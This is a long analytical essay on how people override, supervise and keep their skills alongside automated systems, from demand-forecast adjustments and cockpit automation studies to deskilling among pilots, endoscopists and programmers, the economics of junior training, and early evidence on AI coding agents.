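Firms often let the machine decide first and then allow an employee to change the decision. An override helps only if the employee does better than the machine in the cases she changes. Demand forecasts are a good test of this, because a firm can compare both the computer's forecast and the adjusted one with what customers bought.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, which suggests the planners were too optimistic.

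The difference in size probably arises because people make large changes when they know something specific. A planner who raises a forecast from 1,000 units to 1,500 may know about a promotion that isn't in the computer's data. One who raises it from 1,000 to 1,030 may only feel that the figure looks low. The small change can bring the forecast at most 30 units closer to the correct figure, so it would hardly be worth her time even if it were usually right.

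Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven system for stocking products. The overrides reduced profit on average but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. Such products have a short history, so the system has less data to use, and a merchant who talks to customers may notice a trend before it shows up in the sales figures.

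The retailer needed an experiment to discover this. If a merchant removes a part from the shelves, nobody learns how many customers would have bought it, so ordinary sales records can't show whether the system was right. Similarly, when people stop an AI agent from doing something, they often can't learn what would have happened if they had let it go ahead. To know whether its overrides help, a firm has to record what the machine would have done. Where the outcome depends on the decision, the firm also has to let the machine's choice stand in some randomly chosen cases.

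Both studies suggest that people should override a machine when they have information it lacks, and be more reluctant to when they are only reweighing information it already has. A firm could ask anyone who overrides the machine what information it lacked. The firm could also ignore adjustments below a certain size, and ask for better evidence for raising a forecast than for lowering it.

An average loss from overrides is not enough reason to abolish them. Suppose a retailer's staff overrule its ordering system 200 times a year, at an average loss of $100 each, and once a year they also stop an order for 10,000 units that should have been for 1,000, which saves $50,000. Abolishing overrides would save the firm $20,000 a year but cost it $50,000. It would do better to discourage the 200 overrides but still let staff stop the mistaken order. But staff will catch that order only if they still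 read the orders, and they have less reason to do so as the system improves.

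## Which divisions of work hold up in cockpit and control-room experiments?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why it is so hard to watch a chemical plant run itself. An employee whose job is to catch one bad order a year is in much the same position. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers who think people are unreliable will try to automate them away, and will leave them only the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. Operators are left with those tasks, along with watching the machine and taking over when it fails, whether or not people are good at this mixture of work.

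### Watching and taking over

Even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making people write down the readings was a traditional way to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

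It is also odd to ask operators to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. If it takes more into account than they can, and does so faster, they can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She concluded that if someone must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

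To take over from an automatic system, a person needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A supervisor responding to an alarm gets no such preparation, and the automatic system may have hidden the fault by correcting for it until the fault grew too large. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The crew didn't notice the failure until the autopilot stopped compensating, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it.

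Researchers call what that crew lacked situation awareness. A pilot who has it sees that the airspeed is dropping, understands that an engine is failing, and can predict that the aircraft will stall. People who hand work to a machine tend to lose some of this awareness, which makes them slower to step in. This is part of the out-of-the-loop problem. (Their skill also fades, but over months and years, whereas awareness can go within minutes.)

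An operator's awareness of the situation might fall furthest when the machine chooses the action as well as carrying it out. To choose, a person has to look at the situation and compare what could happen next, whereas somebody who only approves a choice can skip that. People also tend to remember better what they have worked out for themselves. But choosing takes time that they could spend looking at the situation, so we need an experiment to find out which effect is larger.

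### Ten ways to share one task

Kaber and Endsley separated three parts of a decision: thinking up options, selecting one and carrying it out. They gave each part to the person, the computer or both, which produced ten levels of automation. (These are different from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.)

| Level | Thinks up options | Selects one | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
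| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
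| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The person still helps monitor the display at level 9, but the computer does all the monitoring at level 10. Level 3 is the purest case of people choosing what to do and machines doing it.

Thirty university students tried the levels in a simple computer game. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for letting them reach the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random moments and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the game three times and asked the student what was happening in it.

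While the automation worked, the students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they planned alone and the computer helped only with carrying out the plan. They dealt with fewer at the levels where the computer also helped generate options. Whether the person or the computer selected the option made no significant difference.

The ranking is different if we count the boxes that reached the centre. The students missed the most boxes under manual control and the fewest at levels 7 and 8. A firm that counted finished tasks would therefore choose a different division of work from one that counted missed deadlines.

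At levels 3 and 8, students could queue boxes in advance for the computer to process. This batch processing was among the best divisions of work while the automation ran, but when it failed, these students took longest to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Kaber and Endsley think the students had been concentrating on future boxes and paid too little attention to what was happening at the time.

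Action support, at level 2, did well in normal running without the same harm to recovery. The students chose boxes one at a time, and the machine helped eliminate them. This suggests that people who may have to take over should keep doing some of the steps. Another way to keep them involved is to switch control back and forth between person and machine, but Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, warns that each switch burdens the person, whether they are taking control or giving it up.

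The results for awareness were less expected. Students understood the priorities and state of their tasks better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where they did not have to select options alone. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which appears to describe the same experiment, also reports lower workload when the computer selected. Selecting options probably took time away from looking at the boxes. But the students had no other work, so they were likely to spend any time saved watching the screen, whereas a supervisor might spend it on other tasks, such as answering emails.

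Better awareness did not guarantee a better recovery either. At level 8, students understood their tasks comparatively well and still recovered slowly.

The experiment is also an easier test of how people deal with failure than real work is, because a student whose automation fails three times in ten minutes soon learns to expect it, whereas an airline pilot may go years without a serious failure. Thirty students is a small sample for comparing ten levels. The experiment is most useful for separating carrying out a plan from making one, which studies that only compare more and less automation can't do.

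### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris found that intermediate levels of automation were best for keeping people aware and able to return to manual control. Other experiments found no such advantage, or no harm from high automation at all. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend a general pattern that some of them had found in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. More automation goes with better performance and less workload while the machine works, but with worse performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. For example, they would expect a surgeon to work faster and more accurately with a highly automated navigation system, but to do worse if that system made an error than if a simpler one did.

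The experiments measured success in different ways, such as the time to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment by how automated they were and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down. Only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

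The pattern was weaker for awareness, with an average of −0.29. Awareness fell as automation increased in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, one of them Endsley and Kaber's.

The trade-off between routine performance and performance after a breakdown was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. An air traffic system crosses this boundary if it warns of two aircraft on a collision course and also recommends which one should turn. Six experiments compared automation on both sides of the boundary. Their average was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, so automation that chose an action helped more in routine work and hurt performance more when it failed.

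This seems to strongly support leaving the choice to people, but the −0.90 is based on very little data, because only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown. Rankings also show only how consistently recovery is worse with more automation, not by how much, so a firm can't use them to work out whether a year of faster work is worth one bad failure.

In the combined results, each increase in automation tended to add some risk, and there was no safe threshold, so the results don't support a simple preference for intermediate levels. People who may have to take over should therefore keep some part in both choosing actions and carrying them out. This agrees with the success of action support in the box game, although who selected the option mattered less there than the boundary would lead us to expect.

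### A test with nuclear crews

Most of the 18 experiments used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the pattern on licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews worked through realistic procedures with different amounts of computer help. Their situation awareness rose with automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during a failure did not appear.

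Wickens and colleagues object, first, that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The software guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve didn't close. A system that helps people to manage faults could well help them with a faulty valve. A stuck valve is a realistic problem, but it tests whether crews can handle a fault in the plant with the software's help, while the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself fails.

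They also object to the measure of awareness, in which crews judged how important various readings were. A crew can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning also had not measured routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance during a failure. When the crews rated their own experience, they did report more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

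The last objection is that eight crews are too few to show that an effect is absent. Suppose heavy automation makes a crew slower to respond three times out of four. If we only counted how many crews were slower, we would need at least seven of the eight to rule out luck by the usual standard, and that would happen only about 37 per cent of the time. A test that used the crews' response times would be more sensitive, but could still easily miss a moderate effect.

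Jamieson and Skraaning, in a separate reply to Kaber, write that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human factors models had been of little use for predicting performance. This is reason to doubt that results from a game with boxes carry over to trained crews, who can rely on procedures, experience and one another. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex workplaces. Most of the evidence for the trade-off so far comes from novices, and the best-known experiment with evidence against it didn't switch the automation off.

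### Why reliable machines get less attention

In the box game, students had to deal with a failure every few minutes. A supervisor whose machine hasn't failed for a year will probably look at it less often. Researchers call this complacency, in which people trust a machine to work flawlessly and are slower to notice when it fails. Kaber and Endsley note that it usually occurs with highly reliable automation. They describe an airliner that took off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew relied on a warning system that failed, and all but one of the people on board died.

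Paying less attention can be a reasonable choice, although the word "complacency" makes it sound like a fault of character. Suppose a supervisor glances at a machine every 2 minutes, and each glance takes 5 seconds. If she glances every 20 minutes instead, she saves more than 2 minutes an hour, or about 75 hours in a working year of 2,000 hours. But she then takes an average of 10 minutes to notice a fault, instead of 1. The extra glances would waste her time if the machine fails once a year and the fault spoils a few printed labels, but they would be worth 75 hours a year if the fault could overheat a reactor.

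Training an operator to trust the machine less would not remove this trade-off, because the time she spends checking it still has to come from her other work. It makes more sense to decide in advance how often to check, based on how much harm a failure could do if it were found late. Otherwise, how often she checks will depend mostly on how often the machine has failed so far, which is a poor guide to how bad the next failure could be.

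Complacency also affects people who read advice instead of watching dials. A supervisor may miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, or act on a wrong recommendation without checking it. Someone who has the final choice but always accepts the suggested option gets little of the benefit of choosing. In the box game, by contrast, students at levels 2 and 3 had to think up the options themselves.

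### Planning together or calling a play

Several experiments found that performance suffered when a person and a machine planned together. Endsley and Kaber report that performance was significantly worse when a person and a computer generated options jointly than when either did it alone. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because people still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

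An experiment with simulated drones produced a similar result. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, an MIT thesis, people supervised several unmanned aircraft that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. They had one of four levels of help with decisions. At the level called collaborative, the computer predicted when they might have too much to do and suggested ways to avoid it. Performance was worst at this level, which the thesis attributes to an unintended effect of how the display presented the computer's information.

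The highest level, management by exception, in which the machine acts unless the person objects, gave the best performance on several measures, but drones also destroyed friendly targets more often. A commander who looked only at those measures would choose it and discover its main disadvantage later. This is a form of the lumberjack effect in which the harm comes from a mistaken action that nobody stops in time, rather than from the automation breaking down.

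Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a different arrangement in 2007, which they called a delegation interface. The person and the machine share a set of named plans, like a sports team's playbook. The person calls a plan and sets its limits, and the machine fills in the rest. For example, someone supervising a group of security robots might call "search", assign two robots to it, forbid them to enter the car park and give them ten minutes. The software would then work out the routes.

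The person can decide how much detail to give each time. She can specify the route herself if she knows one corridor is blocked, or give only the name of the plan if she is busy. She doesn't have to evaluate a list of suggestions first, which should avoid some of the extra work in the joint-planning experiments. The limits also protect her when she isn't watching. She can use them to rule out the worst options without knowing which of the others is best, as in Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's experiment.

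Calling a play still resembles batch processing in that the supervisor is free to plan the next search once the robots have started. In the box game, the students who planned ahead were the ones who recovered slowly. A delegation interface might therefore need to draw her attention back, for example by having a robot stop at the edge of the car park and wait for an answer. Such a feature would also need testing, because the worst-performing level in the drone experiment showed that information meant to help can make people do worse.

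More automation can also give people time to plan. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots with an autopilot planned in more depth during an aircraft emergency, probably because they didn't also have to fly the aircraft. But they planned in less depth in abnormal weather and similar conditions, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with the problem for them.

### From the control room to the office

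The experiments support having people choose what to do and machines carry it out fairly well in normal operation. This arrangement did well in the box game, and the combined results suggest it is safer than letting machines choose. The support is weaker after a failure, when people who had only queued up work recovered badly.

Office workers usually have more time to work out what is wrong than pilots, who have to keep flying while they do it. A data scientist can put an analysis aside until tomorrow. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. She also recommended shutting a process down automatically if that is simple and cheap, and for most reports it is. Slow recovery, the main weakness of batch processing, therefore matters less in an office.

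The greater danger in an office is that nobody notices the failure. In the box game, control returned to the student when the automation failed, but a language model that has used the wrong sales records doesn't return control to anyone. This is closer to a drone attacking a friendly target than to an autopilot switching off. Most experiments on taking over measure how well people cope once they know they have to, so we can learn little from them about how often the data scientist would miss such an error.

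*AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog post, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in white-collar work, where an agent usually does the work and a person monitors it in case something goes wrong. The comparison is reasonable, but it is only an analogy. For example, the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display may not apply to reading an agent's reports, because each report is different and the reader can choose when to read it.

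The boundary between analysing and choosing is easier to apply. In the AI chain from the first section, the data scientist sees nothing until the machine has chosen an explanation and drafted the report. She could instead look at the analysis, decide what it means, and then have the machine write the report. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and each check takes equally long, this raises the number of checks per finished report from about 1.4 to 2.3, according to Demirer and colleagues' formula.

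One extra check per report is worth doing if the recommendation could lose the retailer a lot of money, but probably not for a routine weekly summary. She also has to do the check before she reads the machine's explanation, or she will only be approving its choice.

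## Can people keep directing work they no longer do?

A data scientist who reads an analysis before an agent explains it has to work out for herself what it means. She can do this because she has built many analyses. If agents take over that work, she may gradually lose the ability, and whoever replaces her may never acquire it. A firm can give its experienced staff some practice, but it will have no successors to train unless it keeps hiring beginners.

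### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, so they are a good group to test for lost skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it.

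The researchers first tested how well the pilots could fly by hand. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to steer turned off. The pilots still flew well without these aids, and strayed off course on approach to the airport in only 1 of 48 assignments. They had more trouble holding the right speed in the busy moments after an abandoned landing.

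The pilots did worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. The researchers took away the flight computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, which all 16 had learned to do but none had practised recently. Nearly all of them could still tune the equipment and fly to the beacon, but four didn't set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six didn't fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made none of these mistakes. The others mostly remembered how to work the equipment, but didn't consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

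The researchers also disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. Almost every pilot noticed each failure, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings went wrong, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the problem.

The pilots kept much of their skill at the controls but had more trouble keeping the overview. This is bad news for planners, who might hope to keep the overview even if they forget how to carry out the steps. For example, after years of directing agents, a data scientist might still be able to write a query but no longer notice that its result can't be right.

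Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. They describe a 1971 experiment that supports the idea that the pilots had forgotten something. Researchers trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and then retested them. Hand-eye skills had lasted, but skills such as recalling procedures and picturing the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly.

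Pilots whose thoughts wandered more in the 2014 simulator sessions also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think these pilots may have stopped following the flight closely while the computer was navigating. But some pilots may be less attentive than others whether or not a computer is navigating.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines a patient's bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software, before and after the centres introduced it.

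According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the study covered 19 experienced endoscopists. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 procedures.

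The decline could have other causes, because the two periods fell at different times of year and the mix of patients may have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time to forget something after years of practice. They may have searched less thoroughly because they had become used to the software pointing things out. HMP Global Learning Network reports that Budzyń and colleagues described a possible effect on "endoscopist behaviour". Doctors may be able to correct such a habit more quickly than they could relearn a lost skill.

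*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens when doctors stop using AI. Thirteen endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, over about 5,000 colonoscopies. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

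| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors almost disappears after adjusting for which doctor did each procedure, because the three with the lowest initial rates did few procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures during the same months.

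However, the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The margin of error also allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which is not much smaller than the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline while AI remained in use, although the doctors may have improved for other reasons during that time. These studies give some reason to worry about how doctors work while AI is available, but little evidence yet that they permanently lose skill.

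### Learning a skill with AI

When beginners fail to learn a skill, it is easier to overlook than when experienced people lose one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI adoption mostly show people using skills they already have, and show much less about whether the next generation is forming new ones.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, worked with an AI chat assistant, and the rest worked without one. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

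The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz. (Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, although all its members finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill somebody supervising an AI needs most. The likely reason is that the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

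More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience. The results therefore apply to people of any age who are learning something new. A senior data scientist who moved to an unfamiliar kind of data might have the same difficulty.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
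|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

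People who had the AI write everything finished only two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked it about concepts, and they learned much less. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked questions may already have been more capable or more curious programmers.

The cost of help may matter too. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was no longer available.

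An agent leaves people even less to do than a chat assistant does. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly, and others with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished the game faster and more accurately, but answered fewer questions about their own code correctly. They then had to add features without the agent. Although they started from better code, they did only slightly better than the chatbot users, and worse after adjustment for the quality of that code.

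With the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot. An employer who saw only the finished code could not tell which students understood it well enough to supervise an agent. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, and describes the same problem. Its results are consistent with the idea that contests that ban AI help identify who has learned from using it.

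The two programming experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so people probably have even fewer errors to learn from.

### How juniors pay for their training

Juniors can learn by doing the work only if an employer lets them do it. The economist Gary Becker explained that firms are reluctant to pay for general training because rivals can hire away workers whose new skills are useful elsewhere. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano describes how firms get round this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm, for example, can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts.

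*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models how AI affects the exchange of routine work for training. A junior can't afford to pay for her training in advance and can't simply promise to pay later, so she does routine work in return. AI can also do routine work, such as reviewing contracts, which makes the junior's work less valuable. But AI may also make a fully trained person more productive, and Rayo described the two effects as being in "a race" (Kellogg Insight, 2026).

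In a simplified version of the race, a junior gives the firm everything she produces until her training ends and keeps everything she produces after that. She can also leave early and earn whatever her knowledge is worth by then. To keep her until the end, the firm must hold back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile.

How much it must hold back depends on how impatient she is. If she discounts future income at a rate r, training that lasts T years has to start her at e^(−rT) of an expert's output, where e is the base of natural logarithms. Her output then grows at the same rate r at which the firm discounts it, so every year of training has the same value to the firm today. The firm's profit is therefore

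T × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the firm more years of the trainee's work, but means she starts with less knowledge. Profit is highest when training lasts T = 1 ÷ r years, where r is the annual discount rate. At a rate of 20 per cent, training lasts five years and she starts at 1 ÷ e, or 37 per cent, of an expert's output.

AI interferes with training if it can already do the work a trainee would do at the start. If AI can do the work of someone half as productive as an expert, the firm has to start the trainee at no less than 50 per cent of an expert's output, which leaves only about three and a half years before she is fully trained. The table gives output and profit in units of what an expert produced in a year before AI.

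| | Expert's yearly output | Output of a novice who can just beat AI | Length of training | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | – | 5 years | 1.84 |
| AI replaces novices | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 years | 1.73 |
| Better AI replaces novices | 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 years | 0.89 |
| AI replaces novices and helps experts | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 years | 2.76 |
| Better AI replaces novices and helps experts | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.1 years | 2.51 |

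Experts also have to spend time teaching. If this lost the firm one year of an expert's output, training would still be worthwhile in every row except the third, where the firm would stop taking juniors.

The newer version of *Training in the Age of AI* compares the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained person produces more than e (about 2.7) times as much as the novice, training is certain to be at least as profitable as before AI. The ratio is 3 in the fourth row of the table. In the last row it is only 1.9, but training is still more profitable than before AI, so a ratio below e is a warning sign but doesn't prove that training will end.

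If the bargain fails, a government could subsidise training, or juniors could borrow to pay for it. The model also assumes that juniors learn whatever the firm teaches them. Shen and Tamkin's results make that doubtful if AI does the exercises.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners for work that AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records covering millions of American workers from ADP, a payroll company. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

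Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses. The gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to do tasks for them. These findings fit Garicano and Rayo's model, in which AI takes over the work that juniors used to do in exchange for training.

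Hiring can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. After the first version of the study appeared in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge other problems that are harder to answer. The gap shrinks when they account for the level of education in each occupation. This could mean that something else has hurt young graduates, or that AI has hurt them because it is good at what they learned in college. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They therefore present their results as early indicators rather than estimates of AI's effect.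 AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

If firms are training fewer people, the shortage of planners will take years to appear. A firm might want to put somebody who is 24 in 2026 in charge of a team of agents in 2036. Until then, a firm that trains nobody saves money and can hire experienced people from firms that do, as long as most firms don't try the same thing.

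### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practise more without automation, especially navigation and diagnosing faults, but their results don't show that this helps. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, yet they did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The researchers suspect that the training covers only a few familiar failures. If so, more of it wouldn't help. Similarly, a data scientist who rebuilt the same weekly report by hand every month might learn little.

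They also suggest computer-based simulators, which they did not test but for which they cite earlier evidence. They propose having pilots watch the automation more actively, but question whether people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

The best evidence is for having people do part of the work themselves. In both programming experiments, people randomly assigned to tools that left more of the work to them understood more afterwards. But both experiments tested people within the same session, so we don't know how long the benefit lasts. Asking the AI for explanations also looks promising, though Shen and Tamkin did not assign anyone to do so.

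Practice also takes time. If a report takes 10 hours by hand and 2 with an agent, doing one report in ten by hand raises the average from 2 hours to 2.8. A firm would use 40 per cent more working time to preserve a skill that it may not need for years, while its competitors could skip the practice and save the money. Airlines face less of this pressure because regulators require every pilot to have recent experience, and no comparable rule applies to most office work.

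### Is directing a skill of its own?

One could object that planners don't need to be good at the work they direct. Prony's mathematicians did not have to practise addition, and a manager can run a factory without having used a lathe. On this view, people learn to direct work through practice at directing it. A data scientist may get better at asking questions, setting limits and choosing what to check by managing fifty agents than by cleaning data herself.

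Some evidence suggests that people can keep directing work they no longer do. The two programmers with the highest average quiz score in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had let the AI write their code and then asked it questions. Among the pilots, those who paid attention to the flight navigated better, although none of them had practised with the beacons.

A factory manager can rely on foremen who understand the lathes and can tell her what has gone wrong. If agents replace the foremen as well as the machinists, she may have nobody to ask. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about web programming beforehand also understood the agent's code better, so knowing the work seems to help a reviewer.

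People also learn from directing work only if they find out when they were wrong. A pilot who flies the wrong heading will probably hear about it from air traffic control, but a data scientist who approves a report based on the wrong sales records may never find out. They could repeat the mistake for years while feeling more and more experienced.

A firm could provide some of the missing feedback by planting errors in its agents' reports and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. It could also compare how many errors are caught by reviewers who used to do the work and by reviewers who have only directed it, to learn how much experience of the work its planners need.

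## How do people and AI agents divide the work today?

Software developers were among the first to hand whole tasks to AI agents, so they provide early evidence on whether experience of the work helps people direct it. Many use Cursor, a code editor that has included an agent since November 2024. A developer tells the agent in ordinary language what she wants. The agent searches the existing code, reads documentation, runs commands and proposes changes, which she can accept or reject.

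### Do experienced developers direct agents better?

Suproteem Sarkar, who teaches finance and applied AI at the University of Chicago, studied 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations that used Cursor. A newsletter, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, describes how he estimated the agent's effect on output. He compared 24 organisations that had Cursor with 8 that did not. After the agent became Cursor's default way of writing code, the first group merged 39 per cent more changes a week relative to the second. (Merging a change means accepting it into the code that a team shares.)

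*The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) also reports that the average merged change did not get significantly smaller and that teams did not reverse significantly more changes afterwards. Oskar Schulz is Cursor's president, so he has an interest in the result, but the small size of the comparison group is a bigger problem. If one of its eight organisations lost a large project and merged 40 per cent less, that alone would lower a simple average of the group by 5 percentage points.

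Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code about 6 per cent more often. They were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send the agent a planning message before asking for code, and developers who planned first accepted more of its code overall. With autocomplete, an older tool that suggests code as the developer types, less experienced developers accepted more. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), Sarkar thinks agents may shift the work from typing code to "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents".

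These differences are small. If the average developer accepted half of the agent's changes, one with 6.6 more years of experience would accept 53 per cent. For planning, the difference is about one more developer in every 60.

Acceptance is also an ambiguous measure of how well somebody directs an agent. A developer may accept code because she asked for the right thing or because she didn't read it closely. Designers accepted the agent's code 14 per cent more often than engineers did, though they are probably not better judges of code. The results are consistent with the idea that experience helps people direct agents, but they would look much the same if experienced developers had better-defined tasks, which are easier for agents, as Schulz suggests they may.

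### Much more code, slightly more software

It takes more work to turn a merged change into a product that people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code, to see how much of the extra work led to new releases. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code while the developer supervises, and agents that plan and carry out a task on their own, then return a finished proposal.

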